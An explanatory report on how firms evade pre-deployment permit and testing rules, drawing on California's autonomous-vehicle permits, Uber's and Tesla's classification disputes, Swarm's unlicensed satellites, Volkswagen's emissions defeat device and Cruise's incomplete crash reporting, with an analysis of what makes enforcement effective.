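# How Developers Evade Pre-Deployment Testing Rules and What Makes Permits Enforceable

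## What is a testing permit, and what does enforcing one require?

A testing permit is a government's permission to try out a product in public before it goes on general sale. Governments require these permits for several technologies that can hurt bystanders, such as aircraft and self-driving cars, and legislators have begun to consider similar rules for the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models. Under a permit regime, a firm needs a regulator's permission before it tests a product or deploys it (makes it available to customers or the public), and can later lose that permission.

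Under a permit regime, operating without permission is itself an offence, so a regulator can act before anyone is hurt. Under much of safety law, a company can put its product on the market first. If something goes wrong, the authorities or the injured can pursue the company, but they have to prove what happened and who was at fault. A permit regime instead requires the applicant to show that its product is safe enough, and doubt counts against the applicant. It also lets the regulator stop the business, which an ordinary fine does not do.

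California has run such a system for self-driving cars since 2014. According to the *Initial Statement of Reasons* (2017) from the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), a 2012 statute required the department to write rules for the safe operation of autonomous vehicles, and the department started with rules for testing with a driver in the car. Rules for driverless testing and for deployment followed.

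### Which cars need a permit

The answer depends on how much of the driving a car is built to do. The usual scale runs from Level 0 (no automation) to Level 5 (full automation) and comes from the engineering standards body SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021). *Levels of Automation*, a guide from the US road-safety agency NHTSA, explains the levels in plain words. At Level 1, the car helps with either steering or speed. At Level 2, it handles both, but the human remains fully responsible. At Level 3, the system drives, and the human must be ready to take over when asked. A Level 4 system needs no human driver within a limited service area, and a Level 5 system needs none anywhere.

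The legal dividing line is between Levels 2 and 3. At Level 2, the person in the driver's seat must "constantly supervise" the system and counts as driving even with both feet off the pedals, according to a handout from the education campaign PAVE (2026).

These grades describe what a system is designed to do and the role the human is meant to play, not how well anyone performs. In SAE International's example, a driver who stops watching the road while using a Level 1 cruise control is still the driver, and the system is still Level 1. The grade applies to whichever feature is switched on, so one car can operate at different levels on the same trip. To determine a car's level, a regulator therefore has to find out what its maker designed it to do, and the maker knows this best and has the most to gain from a particular answer.

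California's trigger, the legal definition that decides whether a product falls under the rule, covers Levels 3 to 5. California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, the testing rules in force since April 2026, extends it to any vehicle "capable or designed with the goal" of operating at those levels. A test car still meets the definition when a human sits in it to monitor and take over. To decide a vehicle's level, the department may use the manufacturer's demonstrations, other agencies' reports and press coverage, so it does not have to rely on the manufacturer's own claims.

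How a service is classified can determine whether it must report safety data. Electrek (2026), a news site that covers electric vehicles, compared two ride services in the San Francisco Bay Area. Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving car company, carries passengers with nobody at the wheel and files quarterly safety data. Tesla keeps a human in the driver's seat, holds the same kind of charter permit as a limousine company, and doesn't have to file that data.

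### California's stages

A manufacturer begins with a permit for testing with a driver. A $3,600 fee covers up to ten cars and twenty test drivers for two years. Before testing on public roads, the manufacturer must test the cars under controlled conditions similar to those they will face there, and prove that it could pay $5 million in damages. A trained test driver must sit in the driver's seat, ready to take over. Members of the public may ride along, but the manufacturer may not charge them.

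The fee is a trivial burden compared with the delay, preparation and disclosure that a permit involves. In 2014 it was $150 for the same number of cars and drivers (Autoblog, 2014), so the fee can hardly explain why Uber refused to apply for a permit in 2016.

Before moving to the second stage, driverless testing, a manufacturer must drive 50,000 miles in autonomous mode with a test driver on public roads. The miles must cover the whole "operational design domain", meaning the places, hours, weather and other conditions for which the system is built. The manufacturer must also keep its first permit valid, or it loses the second.

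Deployment is the third stage, for which California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* requires another 50,000 miles of testing. If the car will run without a driver, those miles must be driven under the driverless permit. Heavy trucks, which California excluded from this process until 2026, need 500,000 miles at each stage, according to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). A deployment permit doesn't expire, but the holder needs new approval every time it wants to enter new territory, add a vehicle model, change its operating hours or raise its top speed by more than 15 miles per hour.

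Few firms get past testing with a driver. The California DMV's March 2025 list, *Autonomous Vehicle Testing Permit Holders*, includes thirty firms permitted to test with a driver, six permitted to test without one and three permitted to deploy.

A firm needs separate approval from the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which licenses charter carriers, to carry passengers. According to CPUC's *Autonomous Vehicle Passenger Service Programs*, a firm with a DMV testing permit can join a pilot programme and give free rides. To charge fares, it needs the DMV's deployment permit and a place in CPUC's deployment programme. A firm offering driverless rides must also submit a passenger safety plan, including how riders find the right car and reach a human when something goes wrong.

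Waymo's latest expansion needed both approvals. The DMV approved new parts of Northern and Southern California and a new vehicle, the Ojai, on 21 November 2025. Waymo sent the Commission its revised safety plan ten weeks later. According to CPUC's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026), staff asked in May for more information on how Waymo keeps unaccompanied minors out of its cars and how it protects riders during major disruptions, and approved the plan on 14 August 2026. The second approval came almost nine months after the first, compared with seven weeks for a similar expansion in early 2024.

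San Diego's transit agency had protested, partly because stalled cars might block its buses and trolleys. Commission staff answered that safe operation on public roads was the DMV's responsibility and that they could only judge whether the passenger plan met the existing rules. This division avoids duplicate review, but it means that the Commission's approval is not a second check on whether the cars drive safely. The Commission does share the principle that regulators should act first. Commissioner Matthew Baker (2026) wrote in *Track 1A Decision*, a proposed ruling, that the Commission must address passenger safety and consumer protection before companies offer the service.

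### What the regulator can see

The DMV approves deployment if the firm has supplied everything required and its testing satisfies the department that the cars pose no "unreasonable risk" of accident, injury or death. Nearly all the evidence comes from the firm. It drives the test miles, counts the hard-braking events and breakdowns, and certifies that the results show the cars are safe. It also writes the safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that its engineering has kept the risk reasonable.

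The rules provide some protection against abuse by requiring someone at the firm to sign each plan or report under penalty of perjury, and by letting the department ask for more data or consult outside experts. But an expert reading a safety case can find a gap in the reasoning much more easily than an incident that the firm left out. The mileage requirement cannot show that the vehicles are safe either, because fatal crashes are so rare per mile that 50,000 miles without one provide almost no evidence of how often they would happen in a large fleet. The department therefore has to judge the firm's methods and, to some degree, its candour.

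When applying for a permit, a firm that knows more than its regulator can present its product as safer than it is. Once it has the permit, it can break the terms with a fair chance that nobody notices.

### When compliance pays

How much the second advantage matters depends on what happens to firms that are caught. The economist Gary Becker (1968), in *Crime and punishment*, analysed law enforcement as a set of choices about how likely offenders are to be caught and how large a punishment they then face, and in what form. A simple condition for permits follows from that approach. A firm that cares only about money complies when

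C ≤ p(F + R)

Here C is the cost of complying, including delay, and p is the chance that the regulator catches and sanctions a breach. F is the fine, and R is the business the firm loses if the regulator withdraws its permit.

For example, suppose compliance costs $50 million, the chance of being caught and sanctioned is 0.2, and the fine is $1 million. The expected fine is then $0.2 million, so the firm expects to save $49.8 million by breaking the rule. Better detection alone would not deter it, since even a firm certain to be caught would pay $1 million to avoid spending $50 million. If the chance of being caught and sanctioned stayed at 0.2, the fine would have to be at least $250 million to deter the firm.

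If the regulator also withdraws the permit, the firm loses $400 million in business. The expected cost of a breach rises to 0.2 × $401 million, or $80.2 million, and complying becomes cheaper. But if the chance of being caught falls to 0.1, the expected cost is $40.1 million and the firm is again better off breaking the rule. This is true whenever the chance of being caught is below about 12.5%. A severe sanction therefore makes up for weak detection only to a point, and a firm that can hide its breaches can lower the chance of being caught below that threshold without any change in the law.

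The regulator can also lower the cost of complying. If faster review cut that cost to $25 million, a 0.1 chance of detection would be enough to meet the condition. R also varies by firm. A company with paying customers has a lot to lose immediately, while one that is still testing loses time and future business. A company that never applied has no permit to withdraw, so the regulator must find another way to stop it.

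Real firms depart from this arithmetic. Managers may misjudge the risk. If they put the chance of being caught at 0.05 when it is really 0.2, they see an expected cost of about $20 million and break a rule that should have deterred them. Employees also act without orders from the top, as when an engineer leaves an awkward event out of a report to meet a deadline, without considering the $400 million at stake for the company. California's deployment rules address this by letting the DMV act against a permit when an employee or contractor submits misleading information. That gives the company a reason to supervise its staff, though it can correct only the problems it discovers.

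Regulators hesitate to use their strongest powers because a suspension may strand customers and put people out of work, and the firm may fight it in court. In Texas, which also authorises driverless vehicles, TxDMV tells the public, including firms, in its *Automated Vehicles Regulatory Program* that it is unlikely to take enforcement action unless a vehicle's operation could result in serious bodily injury or death. In the invented example, if the regulator always fines the firms it catches but withdraws only one in four of their permits, the expected cost of a breach drops from $80.2 million to $20.2 million.

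This is a good argument for smaller sanctions that a regulator will actually use. In the example, a restriction that costs the firm $100 million and follows six in ten breaches deters better than a $400 million revocation that follows one in ten. California has suspended permits, most prominently that of Cruise, General Motors' former robotaxi company, but its 2026 rules also let the DMV reduce a firm's fleet, operating area or hours, or require a human in the car again. Whether the DMV suspends or restricts a permit, the firm must satisfy it that the problem has been dealt with before the sanction ends.

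### Four tests of an enforcement tool

Nobody outside a firm can observe p directly, and C and R are guesses at best, so it is more practical to ask four questions about each enforcement tool, whether a report, an inspection or a suspension.

*Does the permit requirement cover the risky activity?* If it doesn't, the permit rules can't be used to punish the developer, however large their sanctions are. For example, California's reporting rules for autonomous passenger services don't cover Tesla's supervised service in the Bay Area, regardless of how well it drives.

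A firm's report on itself will seldom reveal breaches unless someone else can compare it with another record. Since July 2026, police in California have been able to issue a notice when a driverless car appears to break a traffic law. The manufacturer has 72 hours to respond, according to the law-firm blog Inside Global Tech. Because the notice comes from a police officer, the company does not control that record.

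*Is the information true?* A report can arrive on time and in the right format but still be false or omit important information. Such a report may do more harm than a missing one, because a regulator who believes it will focus on other things. California's rules allow the department to suspend a permit immediately when a manufacturer misrepresents safety information, but the department first has to discover the misrepresentation.

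*Does conduct change?* A firm may pay a fine as a cost of business, move its tests to another state or relabel its product, and carry on as before. Showing that enforcement changed conduct requires evidence that the firm did something it would not otherwise have done, such as pulling cars off the road, repairing a fault or applying for the permit it had avoided. That is hard to establish for a technology that its makers constantly improve for commercial reasons.

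## How do firms argue that a permit rule does not apply to them?

A firm that successfully argues that its product falls outside a permit rule's legal definition avoids the permit, the reports and the sanctions. Uber tried this in California in December 2016, and Tesla has relied on a similar argument for years. Both companies argued that the definition did not cover their cars because a person behind the wheel was watching the road.

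### Uber in San Francisco

Uber's self-driving cars had been on San Francisco's streets for more than a month before the company offered the public rides in them. Late on 13 December 2016, the day before the launch, the DMV noted that twenty companies already held testing permits and said that "Uber shall do the same", according to an Associated Press story that Low (2016) reposted. Permit holders had to pay a $150 fee and tell the state about every crash and every time a person took over from the system, and the public could read these reports. Uber's competitors were accepting that scrutiny, so operating without a permit arguably gave Uber an advantage.

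When Uber began sending self-driving Volvos to some customers who requested an ordinary ride, its launch post acknowledged the debate about permits and said the company did not believe it needed one. Uber argued that the rules covered cars that could drive without anyone controlling or monitoring them, and that its own cars weren't ready to do that. It also said that complex rules could slow innovation, and praised Pittsburgh, Arizona, Nevada and Florida for their approach.

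The DMV's chief counsel replied the same day, in a letter reprinted in Quartz's *California's DMV says Uber "must cease" operating its self-driving cars* (2016). He told Anthony Levandowski, the head of Uber's self-driving group, that the service was illegal until Uber got a permit and that the department would go to court if Uber didn't stop. To show that Uber was testing, he quoted its announcement's promise to "continue to improve our technology through real-world operations". He explained that a permit ensured that a firm could pay for any injuries, trained its drivers, and reported its collisions and safety-related disengagements (switches from automated to human driving).

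On Friday 16 December 2016, state lawyers Neri and Tigno, writing on behalf of the Attorney General, told Uber they would seek an injunction unless it removed the cars immediately (*Department of Motor Vehicles' Communication to Uber*, 2016). Uber refused again that day (Fortune, *Uber Fires Back at California DMV in Self-Driving Car Spat*, 2016).

Uber's fullest case is in *Statement from Anthony Levandowski on Self-Driving in San Francisco*. California's statute applied to technology that could drive a car "without the active physical control or monitoring by a human operator". Levandowski argued that Uber's cars were not autonomous vehicles because they needed a person to monitor them at all times. He compared them to cars with Tesla's Autopilot, a driver-assistance system that thousands of people in the Bay Area used without a permit. The statute, whose definitions LegiScan reproduces,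 excludes cars with lane keeping, adaptive cruise control and similar aids that cannot drive unmonitored. Levandowski said Uber had asked the DMV what made its technology different and had received no answer.

Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor who had followed the drafting of the statute, called this argument "textually plausible but contextually untenable" in Robohub's *Uber must follow California's laws* (2016). The statute's own testing provisions require a human to sit in the car and monitor it. Smith pointed out that if needing a monitor exempted a car from the law, the testing rules would not have covered any vehicle being tested when the law passed or in 2016. He recalled, in comments reproduced in Stanford CIS's *Uber self-driving cars hit the streets of San Francisco*, that people had already discussed this argument in 2012.

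Someone reading the statute literally could reply that the rules would still cover a car that no longer needs its monitor but whose maker keeps one as a precaution. But then the firm would decide when its cars had reached that point, and the permit would apply only after the riskiest testing was over. The legislature is unlikely to have wanted this.

Levandowski's question about Tesla was harder to answer. Smith conceded that Uber and Tesla both relied on drivers to supervise an imperfect system and collected data to improve it, but he distinguished them by purpose. Uber called its cars self-driving and had put them on the road to develop the technology, while Tesla's customers mainly used their cars to get around.

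### Why the state revoked the registrations

Uber kept its cars running for a week. Criticism grew after a video showed one going through a red light outside the San Francisco Museum of Modern Art. The city's bicycle coalition also complained that the cars could not make a legal right turn across a bike lane, according to KQED's *Uber to State*.

The DMV had few ways to stop Uber's self-driving cars. Uber had never applied for a testing permit, so there was none to withdraw. According to the California Senate Committee on Public Safety's *Vehicles* (2018), the police could not impound the cars because the law was unclear. The Attorney General could have asked a judge for an injunction, but the judge might have preferred Uber's reading of the definition. The Register's *Uber's self-driving cars get kicked out of SF, seek refuge in Arizona* (2016) argued that the decision not to sue suggested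 a "lack of confidence in its legal position". That may be right, although a lawsuit could also have left the cars on the road while the court considered it.

However, every car on a public road needs a registration, which the DMV issues. On Wednesday 21 December it revoked the registrations of sixteen Uber cars. According to Business Insider's *Uber caves after DMV gives its self-driving cars the death blow*, the DMV said it had issued them improperly because the cars "were not properly marked as test vehicles". The California DMV's testing rules in force from 2022 require a test car's registration card to identify it as a test car, and the department seems to have relied on an earlier form of this requirement.

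The revocation still depended on the disputed definition, because a car needs the marking only if it is an autonomous test vehicle. But now Uber, rather than the DMV, would have had to go to court, because it would have needed to sue to put its cars back on the road. The DMV also made it easier for Uber to comply by offering to speed up its application and noting that it could issue a permit within 72 hours of receiving a complete application. Uber took the cars off the road that day and sent them to Arizona by truck the next morning. KQED could not establish whether Uber took them off the road before or after the revocation.

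California legislators then tried to give the state more direct powers. An early version of their bill would have allowed fines of up to $25,000 per vehicle per day and barred offenders from applying for a permit for two years, according to the California Assembly Democrats' *San Franciscans Push Bill to Curb Illegal Self-Driving Cars*. By August 2018, only a power to impound remained, according to the California State Assembly's *Concurrence in Senate Amendments* (2018), and police could not stop a car just to check for a permit. The California Senate Committee on Public Safety also questioned how an officer would know whether a car was automated enough to need a permit.

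### Tesla's Level 2 classification

Tesla has avoided such a confrontation. It held a California testing permit by early 2017, according to Fortune's *Uber Gets Permit to Bring Self-Driving Cars Back to California* (2017). But it has kept "Full Self-Driving" (FSD), the software it sells to customers, outside the permit system by classifying it as Level 2, the highest level that needs no permit.

Tesla took this position in letters to the DMV, telling the department in late 2020 that it expected even the finished version of the software's city-driving feature to remain at Level 2. It therefore filed no disengagement reports for the miles its customers drove with FSD, though a permit holder whose own test drivers supervised a similar system would have had to file them.

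In January 2022 the DMV told Tesla that it was reconsidering how it classified the company's software. Shekhawat and Kalia, citing the *Los Angeles Times*, listed the department's reasons: recent software updates, videos of dangerous use, open federal investigations and the opinions of outside experts. A new classification would have required Tesla to disclose its disengagements and all its cars' crashes on public roads, including those under manual control. Four years later, California's regulators still classified Tesla's software as Level 2.

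By then Tesla was also using FSD for its Bay Area ride service, which runs on a charter permit. Pat Tsen, a senior official at the Public Utilities Commission, said in March 2026 that "Tesla is not operating an autonomous vehicle service," as quoted in EVXL's *Tesla's California "Robotaxi" Is a Limo Service, State Regulator Confirms*. The Commission considers the person at the wheel to be the driver, and Tsen compared the service to an Uber driver using FSD on the job. Waymo must report to the Commission the location of each trip, the miles its cars travel, and every case in which a car is stuck for more than two minutes or needs remote help, while Tesla reports none of this.

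Tesla has confirmed the classification itself. In a February 2026 filing with the Commission, it described its ride services in both the Bay Area and Austin as Level 2 systems that rely on human drivers in the cars, with support from remote operators. In the same filing it defended its right to market them as "driverless", "self-driving" and "Robotaxi". (The DMV won a separate case over Tesla's marketing, but that did not decide whether the cars needed a testing permit.)

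In July 2025, officials at the DMV and the Commission said that Tesla held only initial permits and had not applied for any more. EVXL reported that, as of late March 2026, Tesla still had not applied for a permit to run the Bay Area service with autonomous vehicles.

Tesla did apply for approval in Nevada, where regulators in August 2026 allowed it to offer paid rides in up to 5,000 "fully autonomous vehicles" in the Las Vegas area during its first year, according to the Nevada Department of Business & Industry's *Nevada Transportation Authority Approves Autonomous Vehicle Network Applications* (2026). Waymo received approval for up to 1,000. Tesla's reluctance in California is therefore not a general objection to permits.

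### Does a supervising driver settle the matter?

Smith (2021), in *California's AV Testing Rules Apply to Tesla's "FSD"*, made the same argument against Tesla that he had made against Uber five years earlier. He distinguished a system's functional level, which is what its developer thinks it can do now, from its aspirational level, which is what the developer hopes it will eventually do. He agreed that FSD was functionally a driver-assistance system. But its name described a more ambitious goal, and Tesla was giving "beta" versions to selected customers to reach it. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, had said that a public beta was necessary because internal testing could not cover all conditions.

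Tesla also told these customers to keep their hands on the wheel and be ready to act immediately, which is close to what the statute requires of test drivers. Test drivers don't have to be employees, since the statute also allows "other persons designated by the manufacturer". Smith argued that a system can have the "capability" to drive without a human before it can do so safely, and that this is why a human supervises the tests.

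Tesla argues that FSD does not make a car autonomous because it requires "a fully attentive driver." Taken as a general rule, this argument fails for the same reason as Uber's. The 2022 testing rules define a test vehicle as one whose technology performs the whole driving task but requires a human to supervise it continuously, so the need for supervision is not enough to exempt a car.

The details of those rules were more favorable to Tesla. The DMV disregarded a monitor's presence only if the monitor was the manufacturer's employee, contractor or designee, and it defined a designee as someone the manufacturer had identified to the department as a test driver. Tesla treated its customers as ordinary motorists, so it had no reason to identify them as test drivers. On a literal reading, a firm could keep its drivers outside this provision by not naming them.

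Tesla's best argument is that the levels depend on what a car's maker designed the car to do. Tesla can say that it designed the version now on the road for constant supervision, whatever it hopes to sell later. Its 2020 letters are consistent with this. Smith replies that newer editions of the engineering standard that defines the levels warn against classifying a feature as driver assistance "simply because on-road testing requires" a driver to supervise it. When he wrote, California's regulations still referred to an older edition without the warning, but the rules in force from April 2022 refer to the 2021 edition.

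The disagreement is about whether FSD is a finished driver-assistance product or an early version of an automated one. Smith has the better case for the limited beta of 2021, because Tesla chose the drivers, instructed them and said it needed them to test the software. The word "testing" fits less well now. By March 2026 a federal investigation into the software covered about 3.2 million vehicles, and most of their owners are presumably using them for ordinary driving. But if FSD counted as automated, Tesla would still need a permit, because public use of an automated car is deployment, which requires one too.

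### California's 2026 definition

California's new rules make Tesla's position harder to defend. Under the California DMV's *Order to Adopt*, a test car's classification no longer depends on whether someone is monitoring it, so it does not matter who that person is or whether the manufacturer has named its drivers. The definition's phrase "designed with the goal" is also very close to Smith's aspirational level.

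To establish that goal, the department can look beyond what the maker tells it. California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* (2026) says the department added examples of usable evidence, such as demonstrations and media sources, while revising its draft, to show firms what it might rely on. If Tesla demonstrates a car driving itself, the DMV can now treat that as evidence, even if Tesla has told it in writing that the software is Level 2. The DMV could use Nevada's approval in the same way. Tesla might respond that the supervised software in California is a different product from the one in its Nevada cars, and the DMV would then need to find out how similar the two are.

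The new definition allows the DMV to reclassify a vehicle but does not require it to, and the department had already watched FSD improve for years without reclassifying it. A firm could also challenge the definition in court, because the statute refers to the "capability" to drive without a human, and a car whose maker is only aiming for that capability may not have it yet. Separately, the Teamsters union sued in August 2026 to have all of the rules repealed, according to *California's first self-driving trucks are already testing* (Popa, 2026).

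Reclassification by the DMV also would not necessarily change what Tesla must tell the Public Utilities Commission about its ride service. The new rules do not change the Commission's separate requirements for robotaxi companies, according to Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026).

### Open breach: Swarm's satellites

Swarm Technologies, a Californian start-up, applied for permission rather than claiming to be exempt. It asked the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses the radio transmissions of American satellites, to let it launch four satellites, each smaller than a paperback book. The FCC refused in December 2017 because it feared that such small objects would be too hard to track, which would make it harder for other satellites to avoid them. Swarm launched the satellites anyway, on an Indian rocket, in January 2018.

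The FCC had already refused Swarm's application, so it did not have to argue about definitions as the DMV did with Uber. It suspended its approval for Swarm's next launch, planned for that spring, and opened an investigation, in which it also found unauthorised tests of radio equipment on the ground. In December 2018 Swarm agreed to pay $900,000 and to accept closer oversight, including a duty to notify the FCC before future launches. Michael O'Rielly, an FCC commissioner, thought that the fine was probably too small to deter others and that the bad publicity would deter them more.

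The FCC's power to refuse Swarm future licences probably mattered more than the fine. Swarm planned to sell communications through a large network of satellites, and it could not lawfully operate any of them without the agency's permission. It resumed applying for licences, and in October 2019 the FCC approved a network of 150 satellites.

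## How do firms hide a product's behaviour from regulators?

Uber and Tesla disagreed openly with California. The DMV knew their cars were on the road and could see roughly what the cars did. A firm can also accept that a rule covers its product and then mislead the regulator about how the product behaves. Volkswagen built cars that ran cleaner during official tests than in ordinary driving. Cruise left out important facts when it told its regulators about a crash, and Boeing did the same when it told its regulators about a piece of flight-control software.

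### Volkswagen's defeat device

Before a carmaker can sell a model in the United States, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) must certify that its exhaust meets federal limits. For decades the main test took place indoors. A technician ran the car on rollers through a published schedule of speeds while instruments analysed the exhaust. The schedule was always the same so that laboratories could compare results, but this also made it easy for software to recognise.

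From the 2009 model year, Volkswagen sold diesel cars in the United States with software that hid their true emissions from regulators. Regulators call software or hardware that recognises an official test and makes the product behave better during it a defeat device. In its September 2015 notice of violation, the EPA said the software detected tests by checking the position of the steering wheel, the car's speed, how long the engine had been running, and the air pressure. Steering is a useful sign because a car tested on rollers can reach motorway speed while its steering wheel hardly moves.

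When these readings matched a test, the engine computer ran the pollution controls at full strength. Otherwise it switched to a second setting that weakened them. Emissions of nitrogen oxides (NOx), which irritate the lungs and help form smog, then rose to 10 to 40 times the permitted level, depending on the type of driving. The EPA counted almost half a million of these cars in the United States.

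The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a non-profit research group, commissioned the tests that exposed the gap. It expected to find clean cars and hoped to show that diesels could meet American NOx limits, which were stricter than European ones, on the road. Engineers at West Virginia University attached portable analysers to the exhausts of three diesel cars and drove them around California, taking one as far as Seattle.

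*In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (Thompson et al., 2014) reports on-road tests of three diesel cars. A Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the NOx limit and a Volkswagen Passat 5 to 20 times, although both had passed when tested on rollers at a California state laboratory. The third car, a BMW, mostly stayed within the limit, which showed that the equipment worked and that a diesel could comply on real roads.

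These measurements showed a gap but not its cause. A faulty part or a badly tuned engine might also make a car dirtier on the road, and for more than a year Volkswagen offered explanations of this kind to the EPA and the California Air Resources Board, the state's air-pollution regulator. In December 2014 it recalled the cars for a software update that it said would fix the problem. The Board tested repaired cars the following spring and found their emissions still far too high. According to the statement of facts Volkswagen accepted when it pleaded guilty in 2017, it had meanwhile updated the software in existing cars to detect tests more reliably, partly by using the steering wheel's angle.

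The regulators got their admission by telling Volkswagen that they would not certify its 2016 diesels until it could explain the readings. In August 2015 an employee told the California regulators, against his superiors' instructions, that the cars treated emissions differently on the rollers. Volkswagen formally admitted the defeat device on 3 September. The university's tests had put little pressure on the company while it could still blame technical faults, but the regulators were threatening a whole model year of sales. They could do so without first proving that anyone had cheated.

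### Taking the test onto the road

Regulators then made the tests harder to recognise. Within a week of publishing its notice, the EPA told carmakers that it might test any car under normal driving conditions, but did not say which conditions it would use. The European Union went further by making a road test part of the approval of every new model from September 2017 and every new car from September 2019. It had begun preparing this change before the scandal because researchers already knew that European diesels polluted much more on the road than in the laboratory.

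In the European test, a car carries a portable analyser for 90 to 120 minutes through a town, the countryside and a motorway. Traffic and weather make every trip different, so the software can no longer recognise the test by a fixed schedule. The rules at first let cars emit 2.1 times the laboratory limit for NOx on the road, partly to allow for errors in the portable equipment, and later reduced this to 1.43 times.

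The gap between laboratory and road emissions narrowed considerably after Europe introduced a road test. In 2014, ICCT researchers had found that fifteen modern diesels emitted on average about seven times Europe's newest NOx limit on the road. The Real Urban Emissions Initiative, in which ICCT takes part, has since used roadside sensors in several European cities and recorded much lower NOx from diesels that had to pass the road test than from the models just before them. Both groups had the same laboratory limit of 80 milligrams per kilometre, so the new test is the most likely reason for most of the improvement. Carmakers could already buy the equipment that cleans the exhaust, but many had fitted less of it, or used it less, while only the laboratory result counted.

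The European road test applies only between −7°C and 35°C and up to 1,300 metres above sea level, so a carmaker could still weaken the emissions controls outside those limits. Volkswagen had done something similar with the software update it issued in Europe to replace its defeat device. The update cleaned the exhaust fully only between 15°C and 33°C, the sort of weather in which tests took place, so it didn't need to recognise a test. In July 2022 the EU's Court of Justice held that this too was an unlawful defeat device, because much of Europe is colder than 15°C for much of the year.

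### What Cruise knew

Cruise's regulators depended on the company to tell them what had happened in a crash. A road test would not have helped, because the cars behaved the same way whether or not anyone was watching.

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a human-driven Nissan hit a woman who was crossing a San Francisco street against a red light and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi braked hard, ran over her and stopped. It then tried to pull over with her underneath, dragging her about 20 feet at up to 7 miles per hour. According to Cruise, the software had misclassified the frontal collision as a side impact, so it moved the car out of traffic instead of keeping it stopped.

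Cruise (2024) later gave the Public Utilities Commission a report by Quinn Emanuel, a law firm it had hired to investigate its dealings with regulators. The firm interviewed 88 employees and contractors and collected more than 205,000 documents, including staff chat messages that let readers follow the company's actions almost hour by hour.

At first, Cruise worried mainly about the press. Early news stories blamed the robotaxi and did not mention the Nissan, whose driver had fled. Cruise had a 14-second video of the Nissan hitting the woman and showed reporters a version that ended before the robotaxi reached her. Its staff also told reporters that the robotaxi had stopped completely as soon as it hit her. The people who wrote this statement overnight did not yet know it was false.

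At least one contractor at the scene had some idea that the robotaxi had dragged the woman, because he saw blood two to three car lengths from where it finally stopped. At 3:45 a.m. Matt Wood, Cruise's director of systems integrity, told colleagues in a 77-member chat channel that the car had stopped and then driven on for another one or two car lengths. When one of them asked whether the woman had been under it, he said he believed so. More than 100 people attended a crisis meeting at 6 a.m., where staff discussed the dragging, and at 6:28 a.m. someone posted a link in the channel to a 45-second video showing the dragging.

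Cruise's senior leaders met fifteen minutes later. They considered correcting the company's public statement but decided not to. Communications staff kept telling reporters about the "complete stop" well into the afternoon, even though senior members of their team knew by then that it was untrue.

### What Cruise told each agency

That day Cruise briefed five sets of officials. It planned to describe the crash briefly, play the 45-second video and wait for questions. Employees repeatedly told Quinn Emanuel that they had expected officials to understand what happened from the video without further explanation.

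| Officials briefed on 3 October | What Cruise showed them | Did anyone discuss the dragging? |
|---|---|---|
| Mayor's office | The full video, with connection problems | No |
| NHTSA | The full video, which cut out before the car moved again | No |
| DMV and California Highway Patrol | The full video, according to most Cruise staff present; a video ending at the first stop, according to the officials | No |
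| City transit, police and fire departments | The full video, several times and without problems | Yes, after officials asked |
| Public Utilities Commission | Nothing; Cruise's employee recalls offering the video by telephone, and the Commission's analyst denies it | No |

Before the call with NHTSA, the federal road-safety agency, the Cruise team rehearsed what to say. According to notes from the rehearsal, Alicia Fenrick, the deputy general counsel, called the car's second movement the "biggest issue candidly" and thought Cruise would have to explain it. Wood prepared an answer. The team also chose the full video over the 14-second one so that nobody could accuse it of hiding anything.

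During the call, however, Wood's home internet connection kept failing, and the video froze or went blank. At least two participants remembered that he once paused it after the first impact to answer questions and forgot to restart it. NHTSA's staff did not ask about the car moving again after that impact, and nobody at Cruise mentioned it. Afterwards someone marked Wood's prepared answer "[Not discussed]". One of Cruise's lawyers told a colleague that the video had cut out before the car started moving again, and predicted that NHTSA would have questions once it received the complete video, which Cruise sent at 1:40 p.m.

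Cruise's team met the DMV and the Highway Patrol half an hour after the NHTSA call ended. California DMV's *Order of Suspension* (2023) states that the footage shown to the department ended when the car first stopped, and that Cruise did not disclose any further movement. Most of the Cruise employees at the meeting believed Wood had played the full video, though one agreed with the DMV. Several recalled the same connection problems. A forensic search of Wood's computer could not establish whether the full video had been played.

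Whichever video Wood played, Cruise's staff soon realised that the officials had missed the dragging. Fenrick wrote to a colleague that her bigger concern was that no regulator had really understood that the car had moved after running the woman over. Another employee told Quinn Emanuel they had heard that a participant said "we dodged a bullet".

That afternoon's meeting with the city's transit, police and fire officials suggests what would have happened if the earlier calls had gone smoothly. Wood again said nothing about the dragging at first, but this time the video played properly. A fire official asked whether the car had stopped and then moved, and the officials had Wood replay the video as many as six times. Two of the four Cruise employees on the call had never seen it, and both noticed the second movement at once. Showing the video could therefore reveal the dragging without anyone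 describing it, but only if the video played properly, and by that afternoon Cruise knew that it had not for NHTSA.

### The written reports

Cruise could have corrected this in its written reports. An NHTSA order requires companies to report certain crashes within a day and to send an update on the tenth day. The form calls for "a written description of the pre-crash, crash, and post-crash details". Cruise's first report, filed on the afternoon of 3 October, described how the Nissan and then the robotaxi hit the woman, but not how the robotaxi moved off again and dragged her. According to NHTSA's *Consent Order*, the second report followed on 11 October and also left out the dragging. Cruise first disclosed the dragging in a report on 3 November, ten days after the DMV had suspended its permits.

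A paralegal wrote the first two reports. He told Quinn Emanuel that he had not known about the dragging when he filed the first one. Fenrick, whose approval he needed, had discussed the dragging that morning but approved his draft without adding it. For the second report, he asked colleagues in a chat whether there was any news about the incident, particularly about the injured woman. An employee who dealt with the police said there was none, meaning no news of her medical condition. The paralegal thought the answer covered the whole incident and filed the report without showing it to a lawyer.

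Some Cruise employees argued that the form only required them to notify NHTSA of the collision itself, but that is hard to reconcile with the words "post-crash details". The omission did not keep the facts from NHTSA, which already had the full video when the first report arrived. That is probably why the agency found out so quickly. It discovered the omission by watching the video it had asked Cruise to send, according to SFist's *Feds Issue Consent Order to Cruise With $1.5 Million Penalty* (2024). But a report is of little use to a regulator that has to watch every video to check whether the accompanying report is complete.

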